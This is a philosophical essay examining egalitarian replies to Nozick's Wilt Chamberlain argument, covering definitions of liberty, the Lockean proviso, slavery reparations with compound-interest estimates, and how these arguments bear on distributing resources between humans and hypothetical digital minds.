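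Some libertarians readily accept this. A writer in Mises Daily agrees with Cohen that libertarian liberty consists of the permissions people have in a world of private property, and adds that the technically correct name for the doctrine would be "propertarianism". The article also reports the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's proposal to use "freedom" for what is possible and "liberty" for what is permissible. On this usage, the woman at the barrier lacks the liberty to travel because she lacks permission. This distinction makes the discussion clearer, but egalitarians and libertarians would still have to argue about which permissions people ought to have.

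### Whether the conflict depends on the definition

Bader argues in *Liberty and justice* that whether pursuing justice requires restricting liberty depends on how one defines liberty. On a neutral definition, the two inevitably conflict under every theory of justice, including Nozick's. Any just distribution has to be enforced, and enforcing it stops people from using what belongs to others.

If liberty is defined in terms of rights, no theory of justice can conflict with it. Bader distinguishes three situations. I am free to do something if I have a right to do it and nobody violates my rights by stopping me. I am unfree to do it if I have the right and someone does violate it. If I have no such right, I am not free to do it, so stopping me takes no freedom away. Nozick can say that nobody has a right to trespass, so preventing it restricts nobody's liberty. An egalitarian can likewise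 say that nobody has a right to make transfers that upset equal shares, so banning such "capitalist acts between consenting adults" restricts nobody's liberty either.

A follower of Nozick will object that it looks absurd to say the police leave everyone as free as before when they break up the game, since the fans want to pay and Chamberlain wants to be paid. That claim about the police is a trick, or at least no argument for equality. But the libertarian makes the same move when he says that the police left the camper as free as before. Bader concludes that the Chamberlain argument presupposes the entitlement theory instead of establishing it, and that once liberty is defined in terms of justice, it can no longer be a fundamental reason to prefer one theory over another.

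This objection seems right about Nozick's claim that liberty upsets patterns, but it is too quick to dismiss his whole argument. Nozick can still ask, without defining liberty, what people's shares are for if nobody may trade them. That question is a problem for strict egalitarians, but hardly for someone who only wants to tax large receipts.

Both definitions also have consequences that are hard to accept. On the rights-based definition, as Cohen points out, a justly convicted murderer does not become unfree when he goes to prison. On the neutral definition, a policeman who stops a mugger reduces the mugger's freedom. Bader traces the difference to two reasons for caring about liberty. Someone who values liberty as a range of worthwhile opportunities will count every opportunity people have, including those that others may rightly close. Someone who is thinking mainly of the wrong done to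 a person locked in a room will care only about interference that violates a right. Both concerns make sense, which may be why people switch so easily between the definitions.

### Palmer and the rule of law

The libertarian Tom Palmer, who wrote against Cohen in the journal *Critical Review*, appeals to a tradition with a third understanding of freedom. In *Palmer on Republicanism* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the philosopher Philip Pettit quotes Palmer's description of it as "freedom from subjection to the arbitrary will of others". This explains why stopping a mugger does not reduce freedom. The victim was at the mugger's mercy, whereas the mugger is subject only to a law that applies to everyone and that he could have known in advance.

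Property looks quite good by this standard. A person whose home is secure does not have to flatter anyone to keep it, and a trespasser can find out where the boundary is. If anybody could put up a tent anywhere, householders would depend on the goodwill of every passer-by. A libertarian can add that an official who decides each year how much of his money Chamberlain deserves to keep has a kind of power over him that free people should not have to accept.

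But a tax need not work like that. If the legislature publishes the rate before the season and applies it to everyone, the tax depends on nobody's whim, and Chamberlain is no more at the mercy of the tax office than the camper is at the mercy of the police. The woman at the station may be worse placed than Chamberlain if she has to beg a relative for the fare. Pettit says he endorses the definition but would want to add something about what "arbitrary" means. A libertarian may call any tax arbitrary when a majority imposes it on people who object, and an egalitarian may say the same of an owner who can refuse entry for no reason, so agreeing on the definition does not reduce their disagreement about property.

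### Self-ownership as a separate ground

A libertarian can avoid this circularity by starting from rights that do not depend on voluntariness or on any view about just holdings. The usual candidate is self-ownership, the idea that each person has the same rights over their own body and powers that an owner has over a thing. Hardly anyone thinks the state may take a healthy man's kidney to save a stranger, even if the stranger needs it more. Self-ownership explains this judgment without first assuming anything about land or money. If it is true, it gives the rights-based definition a firm basis.

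In his reply to Narveson, Cohen defends self-ownership against philosophers who argue that nobody can own themselves because an owner must be different from the thing owned. But he questions how far self-ownership extends. The garden, the train and the fans' quarters are not parts of anybody's body, so a libertarian needs a further principle to get from owning oneself to owning them.

To show how much depends on that principle, Cohen imagines two people, Able and Infirm, who each fully own themselves and jointly own the land they live on. Able can produce more than enough for both, and Infirm can produce nothing. Neither may use the land without the other's consent, so Infirm can bargain for a share of whatever Able grows. Cohen argues that Able's greater talent would not bring him a greater reward. A libertarian will object that Able's ownership of himself is worth little if he needs permission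 to use the land. Cohen agrees, and replies that the same is true of a worker who owns only himself and needs an employer's permission to earn a living.

Palmer answers that equal shares would not follow even if Able and Infirm did own the land jointly, and that Locke and the jurist Samuel Pufendorf had reasons for rejecting joint ownership which Cohen does not rebut. The second point is more damaging. Joint ownership is a poor model because nobody could pick an apple without everyone else's consent, and earlier writers preferred to say that land at first belonged to no one. But a libertarian who says this still has to explain how one person can make unowned land his and thereby give everyone else a duty to keep off it. Self-ownership doesn't explain this, since the people who have to keep off own themselves too.

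Chamberlain's case is stronger than a landowner's because he sells his own skill. Self-ownership means the state may not force him to play, but it does not by itself determine how much of the fans' money he may keep.

### Whether private property leaves people freer overall

Many defenders of capitalism, including John Gray, would accept the neutral definition and argue that capitalism still provides more freedom than the alternatives. In *Against Cohen On Proletarian Unfreedom*, Gray distinguishes three claims in Cohen's work: that private property makes workers unfree, that workers suffer a collective unfreedom, and that capitalism forces them to sell their labour. He replies to the first that every system of property restricts people. Members of a commune can't use its tractor whenever they like, so such restrictions are not a special objection to capitalism. Gray thinks that capitalist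 institutions promote freedom best, and he argues elsewhere that private property maximises the liberty even of people who own none.

Cohen accepts that common ownership restricts people too, and he never claimed that only capitalism does. But he gives an example in which sharing seems to restrict people less. Two neighbours each own some household tools that the other lacks. Under private property, neither may take the other's drill without permission, even when it is idle. Suppose they agree that each may borrow any tool the other isn't using, and must return it when the owner needs it. They lose a little, since an owner sometimes has to go next door to fetch his own saw and can no longer charge for lending it. Cohen thinks they gain more, because each now has nearly twice as many tools to use.

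Cohen's argument is convincing for two neighbours but harder to extend to a city, where a million people would need someone to keep track of the drills and decide who goes next. Whoever did that would have a good deal of power. Gray draws here on Hayek and, more surprisingly, on the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman. Reiman suggests in Marxian terms that the gap between rival centres of power may be "the space in which freedom occurs", and that state ownership might leave people more exposed to force than capitalism does. This is a claim about how institutions behave, so Cohen's example of two neighbours can't refute it. But like other objections to state ownership, it is a weak argument against a tax.

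Gray also discusses Cohen's account of collective unfreedom, which compares workers to ten people in a locked room with one key that will let out only one of them. Each is free to take the key and leave, provided that nobody else does, but they are not free to leave together. Cohen says that almost any worker might likewise escape by starting a business, though most workers could not all do it. Gray notes that Cohen approved of the social theorist Jon Elster's remark that such structures are found throughout social life. If so, they will occur under socialism as well. For example, a cooperative has room for only a few managers, even if any member could become one.

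Freiman offers the most detailed argument that capitalism does better on liberty than the alternatives. He accepts Cohen's analysis of the train fare but applies it to a train that its workers own together. They will still remove a passenger who hasn't paid or got their permission. Any other way of distributing goods also needs enforcement. If shops gave sweaters to whoever waited longest, someone would have to stop people from pushing to the front, and if the state gave them out by lottery, someone would have to stop the losers from taking one anyway.

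Having made the two systems equal so far, Freiman argues that capitalism permits something extra. In his example, Mayfield bakes bread at home with his own oven. His neighbour Waylon wants to learn the trade, so Mayfield hires him at a steady wage and sells the bread at a profit. Both men like the arrangement, but a socialist state has to forbid it. Under capitalism they could choose either this or a cooperative. Some workers prefer a wage because it leaves the risk and worry to somebody else.

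This is a real freedom, and a socialist who would abolish it owes Mayfield and Waylon a reason. But the comparison is less one-sided than Freiman makes it. Capitalism lets people turn only their own property into common property. If the workers in a mill vote to make it common property, the police will stop them, just as Mayfield's fellow members would stop him from leaving a cooperative with a tenth of its equipment. Anyone who counts only the restriction on Mayfield must assume that the mill rightly belongs to its owner, which brings back the rights-based definition.

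Freiman's argument about wealth is stronger because it starts from Cohen's own view that money is a licence to act without being stopped. If Cohen is right, whatever makes ordinary people richer also makes them freer. Americans spent 14% of household income on clothing in 1900 and 3% in 2018. For a household with an income of $50,000, the difference is $5,500 a year, which it can spend on train fares or save so that someone can quit a bad job. Freiman credits the fall to competition, which gives sellers a reason to make more sweaters that they lack when people get sweaters by queueing.

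The figures don't show how much of the fall was due to private ownership rather than new machinery, but egalitarians shouldn't dismiss the point. A tax that made the economy much poorer would take licences from people who had no dealings with Chamberlain. However, Freiman is arguing against socialism, which he distinguishes from redistribution. He suggests that a capitalist state could pay everyone a basic income so that workers could leave jobs they disliked, and he admits that Nozick could not accept this. A tax on Chamberlain that paid for such an income would pass Freiman's test if it left people enough incentive to work.

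### Adding up gains and losses

Whether a tax increases freedom overall depends partly on how one counts. Moving $200,000 from Chamberlain to a million fans leaves the same number of dollars, and so in one sense the same amount of licence. Chamberlain can no longer buy a mansion, which no fan could buy anyway, and each fan can buy one more small thing. If what matters is the range of options open to a single person, the tax may well reduce freedom, because it takes away one very wide range and only slightly widens each fan's. If what matters is how much people need the options they gain, the answer depends on who gets the money. A fan who already has enough will hardly notice 20 cents, but the same $200,000 could give $20 each to ten thousand people in the position of the woman in Cohen's example, and $20 might get her to Bristol.

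Bader thinks that both comparisons, of how much freedom a system provides and how worthwhile that freedom is, are largely empirical once there is a way to measure freedom. The philosophers David Schmidtz and Jason Brennan reach a similar view from a position friendlier to markets. According to Cato Unbound's *Is Liberty an Inherently Social Concept?* (2010), they hold that analysing the concept of liberty cannot settle disputes over the role of government, which depend on evidence about how well governments perform that role. Friedman (1997) makes the point more harshly in *What's wrong with libertarianism*, arguing that the philosophical case for libertarianism can't persuade anyone who lacks strong practical reasons of this kind.

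Liberty alone is therefore not enough to decide between Nozick's system and one that taxes Chamberlain. He can't object to the tax merely because it stops him from doing what he wants, since property rules do the same to the man in the tent. But Cohen's cases don't show that the tax would leave people with more freedom in total. The fans gain some and Chamberlain loses some, and an egalitarian who thinks their gain outweighs his loss still has to argue for that.

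## Limits on holdings inside Nozick's own theory

Nozick's entitlement theory itself limits what owners may do and keep, through the Lockean proviso and the principle of rectification, and egalitarians have used both against him.

### How the proviso works

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* Nozick asks why mixing one's labour with unowned land should make it one's own, as Locke thought. If he poured a can of his tomato juice into the sea and it spread evenly through the water, he would presumably lose the juice without coming to own the sea. He doesn't offer a full theory of how people come to own unowned things, but he assumes that any adequate one will include a version of Locke's condition that there be "enough and as good left in common for others".

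Read strictly, this condition seems to rule out all ownership. Suppose the land has run out and Z has none to claim. Y, who took the last plot, left Z worse off, so Y's claim fails. But then X, whose claim was the last valid one, left Y worse off in the same way, and the same reasoning defeats every earlier claim, back to that of A, the first person to claim any land. Nozick avoids this result by distinguishing the loss of a chance to own land from the loss of its use, as when Z can no longer gather food where he once did. Nozick's proviso counts only the loss of use, and it permits even that if the new owner compensates Z. He also thinks the benefits of private property, such as more efficient production and a wider choice of employers, help make up for the loss.

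The proviso limits later sales too, because Nozick writes that each title carries the proviso's "historical shadow." If nobody may claim all the drinking water in the world, nobody may claim some of it and buy the rest. Suppose ten people own the only ten springs, and a buyer makes each of them a secret offer on the same day. They all accept, each expecting to buy water from the others. Nobody has used force or lied, but Nozick holds that the buyer may not treat all ten springs as ordinary property. The same limit applies if a drought leaves only one spring, as with the last waterhole in the desert.

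Nozick holds that the owner of a spring never had a right to charge whatever he liked for the last water, because the conditions on acquiring the spring already excluded that right. He therefore denies that an emergency overrides the owner's rights in such cases.

### Whether this is an end-state principle

The drought changes what the owner may do, although his conduct and the history of his title stay the same. His rights therefore depend partly on how other people are faring now, as they would under an end-state principle. The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, finds it inconsistent that Nozick dismisses end-state arguments and a few pages later makes property depend on whether others end up worse off.

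Nozick answers with a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his terms. Like the owner of the last spring, he controls the whole supply of something people need to stay alive. An end-state principle would have to treat the two alike because the resulting situation is the same, but the proviso distinguishes them because the researcher took nothing that others would otherwise have had. Nozick suggests in a note that the spring owner's position would also be different if the spring had survived because of special precautions he took.

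This answer shows that the proviso is not an end-state principle as Nozick defines the term, since the history of the holding still matters. It defends his case against patterned principles less well. Nozick called it gimmicky to include a duty to pass on part of one's income in the rules of transfer, but he includes a limit on buying up springs in those same rules. An egalitarian can argue that taxing Chamberlain overrides no right because his title to the money was limited from the start, which is how Nozick defends the limit on owning the spring.

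A follower of Nozick can reply that the proviso differs from an egalitarian limit on holdings in two ways. The proviso compares each person with how that person would have fared without the appropriation, so it doesn't require anyone's share to match anyone else's. It would also rarely apply, because buying up a scarce thing raises the price of what remains, and Nozick believes that a free market will never breach the proviso in practice. So the proviso doesn't support equality, but it does mean that an egalitarian limit can't be wrong merely because it restricts what owners may do with things they acquired innocently.

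### Worse off than what?

How much the proviso requires depends on the baseline, the situation we compare people's present position with. Suppose a woman could gather ten baskets of food a month if nobody owned any land. With all the land privately owned, she earns fifteen as a farm worker. If the largest landowners were also taxed, she would have twenty. Nozick compares her present position with the one in which nobody owns land, so on his view she has gained five baskets and has no complaint. Someone who compares it with the taxed system will say she has lost five.

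Quiggin asks "compared to what?" He argues that Nozick can't mean compared to the present, because many people would lose by a move to a minimal state, and that he must mean something like Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all. Hobbes used the same starting point to defend unlimited government, so Quiggin thinks the two arguments refute each other. The philosopher Chris Bertram corrects him in a comment on the post, pointing out that Nozick's baseline is the condition before anyone has taken anything into private ownership, which need not be a war.

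Quiggin's choice of the present as the baseline isn't obviously right either. The proviso concerns what a person loses when someone else takes an unowned thing, and losing a state pension isn't a loss of that kind. But his question still needs an answer. Nozick admits that fixing the baseline requires more investigation than he gives it, and says the baseline is so low that only a catastrophe or a desert-island case could breach the proviso. The woman on the farm may reasonably ask why she should obey a system that does slightly better than gathering wild food when another would do better still.

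### Repairing past injustice

The proviso matters mostly in hypothetical cases, but rectification applies to every country with a history of conquest or slavery. Nozick only outlines it. Roughly, people should have what they would have had if nobody had violated anyone's rights. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021), a set of teaching notes, calls this a counterfactual test and introduces it with the philosopher Bernard Boxill's example of a stolen bicycle. If the thief gives the bicycle away and the owner dies, the recipient should give it to the owner's heir, even if he didn't know it was stolen.

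The principle has awkward consequences for people who appeal to Nozick against redistribution. Philosophie.ch (2023) describes his book as an influence on the American right and asks whether it justifies rejecting reparations for slavery. Some libertarians think it supports reparations. In *Contra Horowitz*, Amos and Block argue that plantation land belongs to the heirs of the enslaved people who first worked it. Block also defends Chamberlain's right to his earnings, which is consistent with this position.

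Lewis and Usmani (2025), in *The Libertarian Case Against Property*, go much further, arguing that libertarianism of Nozick's kind implies "astronomically large" reparations, which undermine the existing distribution of property in perpetuity. They calculate the debt with a "quasi-trustee" model. A trustee who keeps someone else's money owes the owner both the original sum and what it has earned. If slaveholders stood in a similar position towards the people whose work they took, the debt would have grown every year it went unpaid. Lewis and Usmani describe their estimates as biased downwards, but still conclude that American slavery alone calls the world's entire stock of wealth into question.

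### What interest does to the debt

Older estimates show how compound interest can make a debt so large. The Colorado Independent's *The Interest Rate For Slavery Reparations* reports a calculation by the Chicago economist Robert Fogel, who put the wages taken from enslaved people at $24 billion in 1860. Compounded over 142 years, the debt came to $97 trillion at 6% interest and $1.6 trillion at 3%.

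The table carries Fogel's figure forward to 2022, when American households owned about $139 trillion, according to Lewis and Usmani's *The Currency of Racial Justice* (2025).

| Annual interest | Value in 2022 of $24 billion owed in 1860 | Share of US household wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.9 trillion | 2% |
| 4% | $14 trillion | 10% |
| 5% | $65 trillion | 47% |
| 6% | $302 trillion | 217% |

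The starting sum also matters. An interview in UConn Magazine (2020) describes an estimate that multiplies the hours enslaved people worked by a wage. At 3% interest, it comes to $14 trillion in 2009 dollars, which the researcher calls super conservative. At 6%, which the researcher thinks is more realistic for the period, it reaches quadrillions, more than all the wealth in the world.

A result of that kind reflects compound interest as much as slavery. At 6%, one stolen dollar grows to more than $300 trillion within 575 years, so almost any medieval theft would put the whole world in debt. No family could have earned that return for so long, because the world has never produced enough to pay it. A realistic estimate of what the descendants of enslaved people would have had without slavery has to allow for wages their ancestors would have spent and investments that would have failed. That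 estimate would still be very large, but far smaller than the figure in the last row of the table.

One reply uses the trustee model, under which an employer who withholds a worker's pay for ten years can't reduce the debt by showing that the worker would have spent the money on drink. That seems right, and it is a good reason to charge interest even where the counterfactual test would not. But a trustee's debt grows because somebody still has the money or ought to have it. If a slaveholder lost everything in the Civil War and left his children nothing, it is hard to see whose property the next 150 years of interest should come from.

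The interest rate also determines whether anyone could ever repay the debt. A debt of $302 trillion at 6% adds $18 trillion in interest each year, while a debt of $2.9 trillion at 3% adds about $87 billion, and a government could pay it off within a generation. The claim that past injustice undermines property for ever therefore depends on a rate so high that the debt grows faster than anyone could repay it.

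### Heirs and present holders

Most people alive today would not have been born if slavery had never existed, so descendants can't easily claim what they themselves would have had without it. A simpler argument is that they inherit their ancestors' claims. An enslaved woman who died without her wages had a claim to them, which passed to her children like any other property. This avoids speculation about who would have existed, but dividing the money is still difficult. Enslaved people could not make valid wills, and a person has up to 64 ancestors six generations back. If those ancestors include both slaveholders and people they enslaved, the descendant would both owe money and be owed it.

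Deciding who has to pay is even harder. Someone still has the stolen land, as with the bicycle, but the slaveholder spent the unpaid wages long ago. A welder in a Korean shipyard has savings from her own work, and neither she nor her family ever owned a slave. Lester's *A Libertarian Response to Macleod 2012* replies to a philosopher's argument that the history of unjust acquisition obliges rich libertarians to give away everything they have above an equal share. Lester asks how much property is really illegitimate or inherited, why people should lose what they legitimately inherited, and who bears the burden of proof. In most courts, the welder would not have to prove that she acquired her savings legitimately.

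Nozick's theory is less favorable to the welder, because a bad title stays bad however often the property changes hands. If a cotton planter paid a British shipbuilder with money he had no right to, the shipbuilder had no right to it either, and neither did the workers who received it as wages. After 150 years of trade, nobody can trace that money. This gives some support to the claim that slavery calls all wealth into question, even if no interest is counted. But the possibility that some of the welder's savings derive from stolen money does not show that she owes all of them to somebody.

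A libertarian could protect an innocent seller with a time limit on claims, or with a rule that she may keep what buyers pay her. Legal systems have such rules because trade would be impossible without them. But to adopt one, a follower of Nozick would have to let the convenience of a rule decide who owns what. Hume defended property in this way, and many egalitarians defend taxes in the same way.

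Slavery is also only one injustice among many. In a survey of libertarian views on reparations, Jason Lee Byas quotes the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who thought that existing land titles came from violence and fraud and wanted everyone to own land collectively and rent it out. Quiggin adds a more recent source of doubt. Nozick puts taxation on a par with forced labour, so by his account a teacher who buys a house with a tax-funded salary has bought it with the proceeds of forced labour. Ankum quotes Nahshon Perez's conclusion that strict rectification would leave "virtually no secured cases of ownership" and would in practice amount to redistribution.

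Nozick allowed that past injustices might be so great that repairing them would require a more extensive state for a time. He suggested that a rough rule for repairing them might be to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. This is close to Rawls's principle, but Nozick's reason for it is that victims of injustice and their descendants are probably among the worst off. With better evidence about who was wronged, the two principles would diverge, because under Nozick's a rich descendant of enslaved people could have a claim to compensation and a poor family that nobody had wronged would not.

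### If nobody owns the land

Spafford (2023) argues in *Entitlement Theory without Entitlements* that the problem lies in the first acquisitions, so better records of later thefts would not solve it. The chapter is from *Social Anarchism and the Rejection of Moral Tyranny*, which argues that the proviso lets people own their own bodies but practically nothing else. When someone claims a field, everyone else acquires a duty to keep off it. If they all complied, some would be worse off than if nobody had claimed the field, so the claim fails under the proviso.

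Nozick would reject the comparison because he asks whether non-owners are worse off under a whole system of private property, including its jobs and cheaper goods. A gatherer who loses one berry patch to a fence may still gain from the system that permits fences. Spafford's result depends on judging each appropriation by itself. A libertarian has some reason to resist that, but must then explain why benefits from other people's farms should excuse the person who fenced the berry patch.

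Spafford holds that the fields are unowned but that people still have some claims over unowned things. Without such claims, anyone would be free to use anything, and a scavenger could carry off a farmer's whole harvest and owe nothing. Spafford rejects this with a "moral tyranny constraint", which excludes any theory that would allow one person, by a free choice with foreseeable effects, to leave others with less even if everyone did what the theory required. Spafford argues for luck-egalitarian claims, under which nobody may use unowned resources in a way that leaves others worse off, unless their own choices justify the difference.

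The constraint doesn't establish equality by itself. Spafford acknowledges that a theory guaranteeing one person a much larger share than everyone else could also satisfy it, provided the shares were secure. He points out that libertarians already hold that people start with equal rights, and argues that any rights to shares of unowned things should be equal too. Libertarians may answer that they meant an equal right not to suffer interference, not a right to an equal share. The step to equality is therefore the weakest in the argument, although it is fair to ask libertarians what other division of unowned land they would prefer.

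Spafford then applies the view to the Chamberlain example. Nozick needs the fans to own their quarters, since on his theory people can't transfer a right to something they merely possess. If the fans own them, luck-egalitarian claims, which cover only unowned things, don't apply. Chamberlain may then keep the money, and D2 is just. If the fans don't own their quarters, they have no title to give him, and Nozick's argument fails at its first step. Spafford can therefore accept both Nozick's verdict on the example and an egalitarian view of the actual world.

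Nagel's reply attaches a tax to ownership under D1, whereas Spafford leaves ownership as strong as Nozick wants it but denies that people own anything outside their own bodies. Spafford's argument requires a very strict condition on acquiring things, which an egalitarian who only wants to tax large incomes doesn't need to accept. If the objection concerned only the value of raw nature, much less money would be at stake. Nozick cites an estimate by the economist David Friedman that rent from unimproved land and the price of raw materials in the ground make up at most 5% of American national income. If income averaged $50,000 a person, dividing that amount equally would give each person at most $2,500 a year.

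### Actual fortunes and the imagined one

These arguments could support the conclusion that actual holdings lack the history the entitlement theory demands, or the quite different conclusion that the theory is mistaken. Critics who cite slavery and conquest are applying Nozick's principles, so their evidence supports the first conclusion but can't by itself show that the principles are false. A critic may add that a theory must be wrong if it puts nearly everyone's property in doubt, but a convinced libertarian can reply that the world really is that unjust.

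In the Chamberlain story, Nozick lets the reader stipulate that D1 is just, so if the argument from D1 to D2 is otherwise sound, it remains sound however many real fortunes began in theft. Spafford's argument doesn't refute the story either, since it allows that people could own things if everyone consented or if nothing were scarce.

The proviso bears more directly on the ideal theory, because it would apply even if nobody had ever stolen anything. By including it, Nozick accepts limits on what innocent owners may do, which removes one general objection to egalitarian limits. But the proviso doesn't show that D2 breaches any such limit, because Chamberlain's $250,000 doesn't deprive anyone of a necessity such as water.

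The history of holdings matters when people cite the Chamberlain story against an actual tax. A real star's fans pay with money from wages, rents and inheritances, and anyone who makes this argument is assuming that the money is sufficiently free of past injustice. On Nozick's principles, that person first has to show that the tax isn't part of what rectification requires.

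## What the replies imply for moving human wealth to digital minds

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick also attacked utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so that a utilitarian would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that advanced AI could make such creatures real. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from a given amount of resources than a human does. The likely candidates are digital minds, which run on computer hardware and have interests that count morally. Digital minds are still "largely hypothetical", according to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026).

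Shulman and Bostrom think that people who reject utilitarianism still face a problem, because super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and natural resources even if nobody violates anyone's rights. How much humans could then keep would depend partly on the strength of their property rights, which is also at issue in the dispute about Chamberlain's earnings. But Shulman and Bostrom do not discuss Chamberlain, and Cohen, Nagel and Fried were writing about humans, so applying the egalitarian replies to digital minds goes beyond what any of them argued.

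### Claims that violate nobody's rights

Benefiting digital minds might take few resources. Running a computer may come to cost much less than feeding and housing a human. A mind on fast hardware could live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and its designers could leave out the boredom that limits human pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

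A simple utilitarian would give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom note that many ethical views reject this. Deontological theories, which hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as impermissible.

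However, ordinary principles of welfare and democracy could have a similar effect. Suppose a state has $2 million a year for a basic income and 100 human citizens, who get $20,000 each. If 9,900 digital minds join them with equal claims, everyone gets $200, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would not keep a human alive. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes, and could use them to change tax rates and property law.

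Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could claim a special privilege, since states already favour their own members over needier foreigners. But digital minds who worked as advisers or administrators might be members too. Limits on copying digital minds are a more promising defence. If humans could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond to cover each child's needs. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules for digital minds may be acceptable.

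Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Humans might still get at least 90% of the benefit of having everything, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. They consider preserving human property rights defensible as part of such a compromise, whether or not the best moral theory would require it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) see a plausible case for humanity keeping a larger share, for example 10% of accessible natural resources and wealth.

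In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" never explains where the figure of 90% comes from. He supposes the reasoning is that extra resources do people less and less good once they are rich, but Bostrom had earlier suggested that future humans might find expensive new ways to live better. Timing also matters, because a 0.01% share is worth as much as everything people own today only once total wealth has grown 10,000-fold. Before then, the same division would make humans poorer than they are now, and at today's level of wealth it would be a catastrophe.

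### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in early 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the probability that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

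The experts were more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. Caviola and Saad asked them to assume that the first digital mind appears by 2040. They then asked what share of digital minds' total welfare would, ten years after that first mind appears, belong to individuals with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the mean 23.1%, but the most common answer was 0%. Some respondents saw no commercial reason to build such minds, and others doubted that "1,000 times" means anything when applied to experience.

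These answers do not count against everything Shulman and Bostrom fear, because the survey was about capacity and their definition of a super-beneficiary is about efficiency. A mind that cost a dollar a year to run and had an ordinary human capacity for happiness would meet their definition but not the survey's. Large numbers of digital minds could also create the problem even if none were super-beneficiaries. Mathers points out that Shulman and Bostrom conflate these possibilities when they list rapid reproduction as a way to become a super-beneficiary, since a being does not use resources more efficiently just because there are many others like it. The experts' median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and a billion minds with ordinary claims would be enough to exhaust a basic income.

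### Taxing humans to support digital minds

If Nagel is right that people hold their wealth on terms that include taxation, humans have no absolute right that rules out a tax to support digital minds. But his reply does not show that anyone should levy one. A state may be entitled to tax Chamberlain and still have no duty to spend the money on a particular group. To justify the transfer, someone would also need a premise about who has claims of justice and what those claims entitle them to.

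Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, offer a premise of the first kind. For Rawls, a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feelings, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person with claims on society. They do not think current systems qualify.

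This premise would bring some AI systems into the group that shares in D1, but it would not support the enormous claims of super-beneficiaries, because Rawls does not measure citizens' claims by the intensity of their wants. A mind that would enjoy $1,000 a thousand times as much as a human would have no greater claim to it for that reason. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also doubt that principles of justice designed for humans would suit beings that can copy themselves, merge and live indefinitely. Even "one person, one vote" becomes unclear if a voter can split into a hundred copies on election morning.

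*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers another possible premise, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It begins with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps and kept them secret for more than a century while women and babies died in difficult births. The paper's argument is about humans, and it supports sharing the gains from AI with people who own none of it. But one of its grounds is that nobody should be worse off through bad luck in the circumstances of their birth. That might extend to digital minds, which do not choose to come into existence owning nothing.

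An egalitarian who cares about how well lives go would favour whoever is worse off. A super-beneficiary, meaning a digital mind that gains more wellbeing from each dollar than a human does, may already be happier than any human, in which case this egalitarian would give it less. The principle of giving most to whoever gains most is utilitarian, and Rawls and Nozick both rejected utilitarianism. Egalitarian replies to Nozick therefore do little to support the largest transfers that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, although they may support help for digital minds that are badly off.

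Equal treatment doesn't have to mean equal payments either. Mathers observes that many states pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and that few people call this unfair to everyone else. Suppose a human needs $15,000 a year to live and a digital mind needs $50. The $2 million budget then covers all 100 humans and 9,900 digital minds, with $5,000 left over. Another 100 copies would use up that remainder, so this answer works only if something limits copying.

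### Minds that arrive when people already own everything

Cohen counted people not yet born among the third parties to the Chamberlain exchange. A digital mind created in 2050 would fit his argument even better than the fan's daughter, because she inherits $50 and the mind may own nothing, not even the computer it runs on.

A digital mind would have trouble appealing to Nozick's Lockean proviso. A human can point to berries she might have gathered if nobody owned the land, but without owners and factories there would probably be no computers, and so no digital minds. A libertarian could conclude that the mind's creators have not harmed it, provided its life is worth living. However, parents could say the same of a child they raised as an unpaid servant, and hardly anyone would accept that.

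The comparison with parents also suggests who should pay. A company that builds a digital mind decides that a being with needs will exist, whereas the fans did not create the farmer's future customers. So the duty to support that mind seems to fall on the company before it falls on humans who had no say. Shulman and Bostrom's bond would make the creator pay. If a mind costs $50 a year to run and the bond earns 2% above inflation, $2,500 would support it indefinitely, and a company that wanted 1,000 minds would have to deposit $2.5 million. A mind that copied itself would have to post a bond for the copy.

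Owners could also avoid these claims by not creating such minds. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the argument that humans have reason not to create super-beneficiaries because of what humans would then owe them. A mind that never exists has no effective share to lose, so the third-party reply applies only once such minds exist and gives nobody a duty to create them.

Claims to natural resources are easier to meet when nobody owns the resources yet. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the vast majority of the solar system's resources are in outer space, and that current property arrangements offer no stable framework for dividing them. Giving digital minds a share of the asteroids would not take away any human's house or savings. An egalitarian who wants to provide for digital minds could start with these resources, although that would not help a mind that needs electricity this year.

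### Large holders and modest ones

The power reply applies to any large fortune, whether its owner is a human or a digital mind. It gives little reason to take anything from a nurse with a house and $50,000 in savings, because these give her hardly any power over others. It also counts against the 99.99% transfer, which would let digital minds dominate humans unless strong institutions prevented it.

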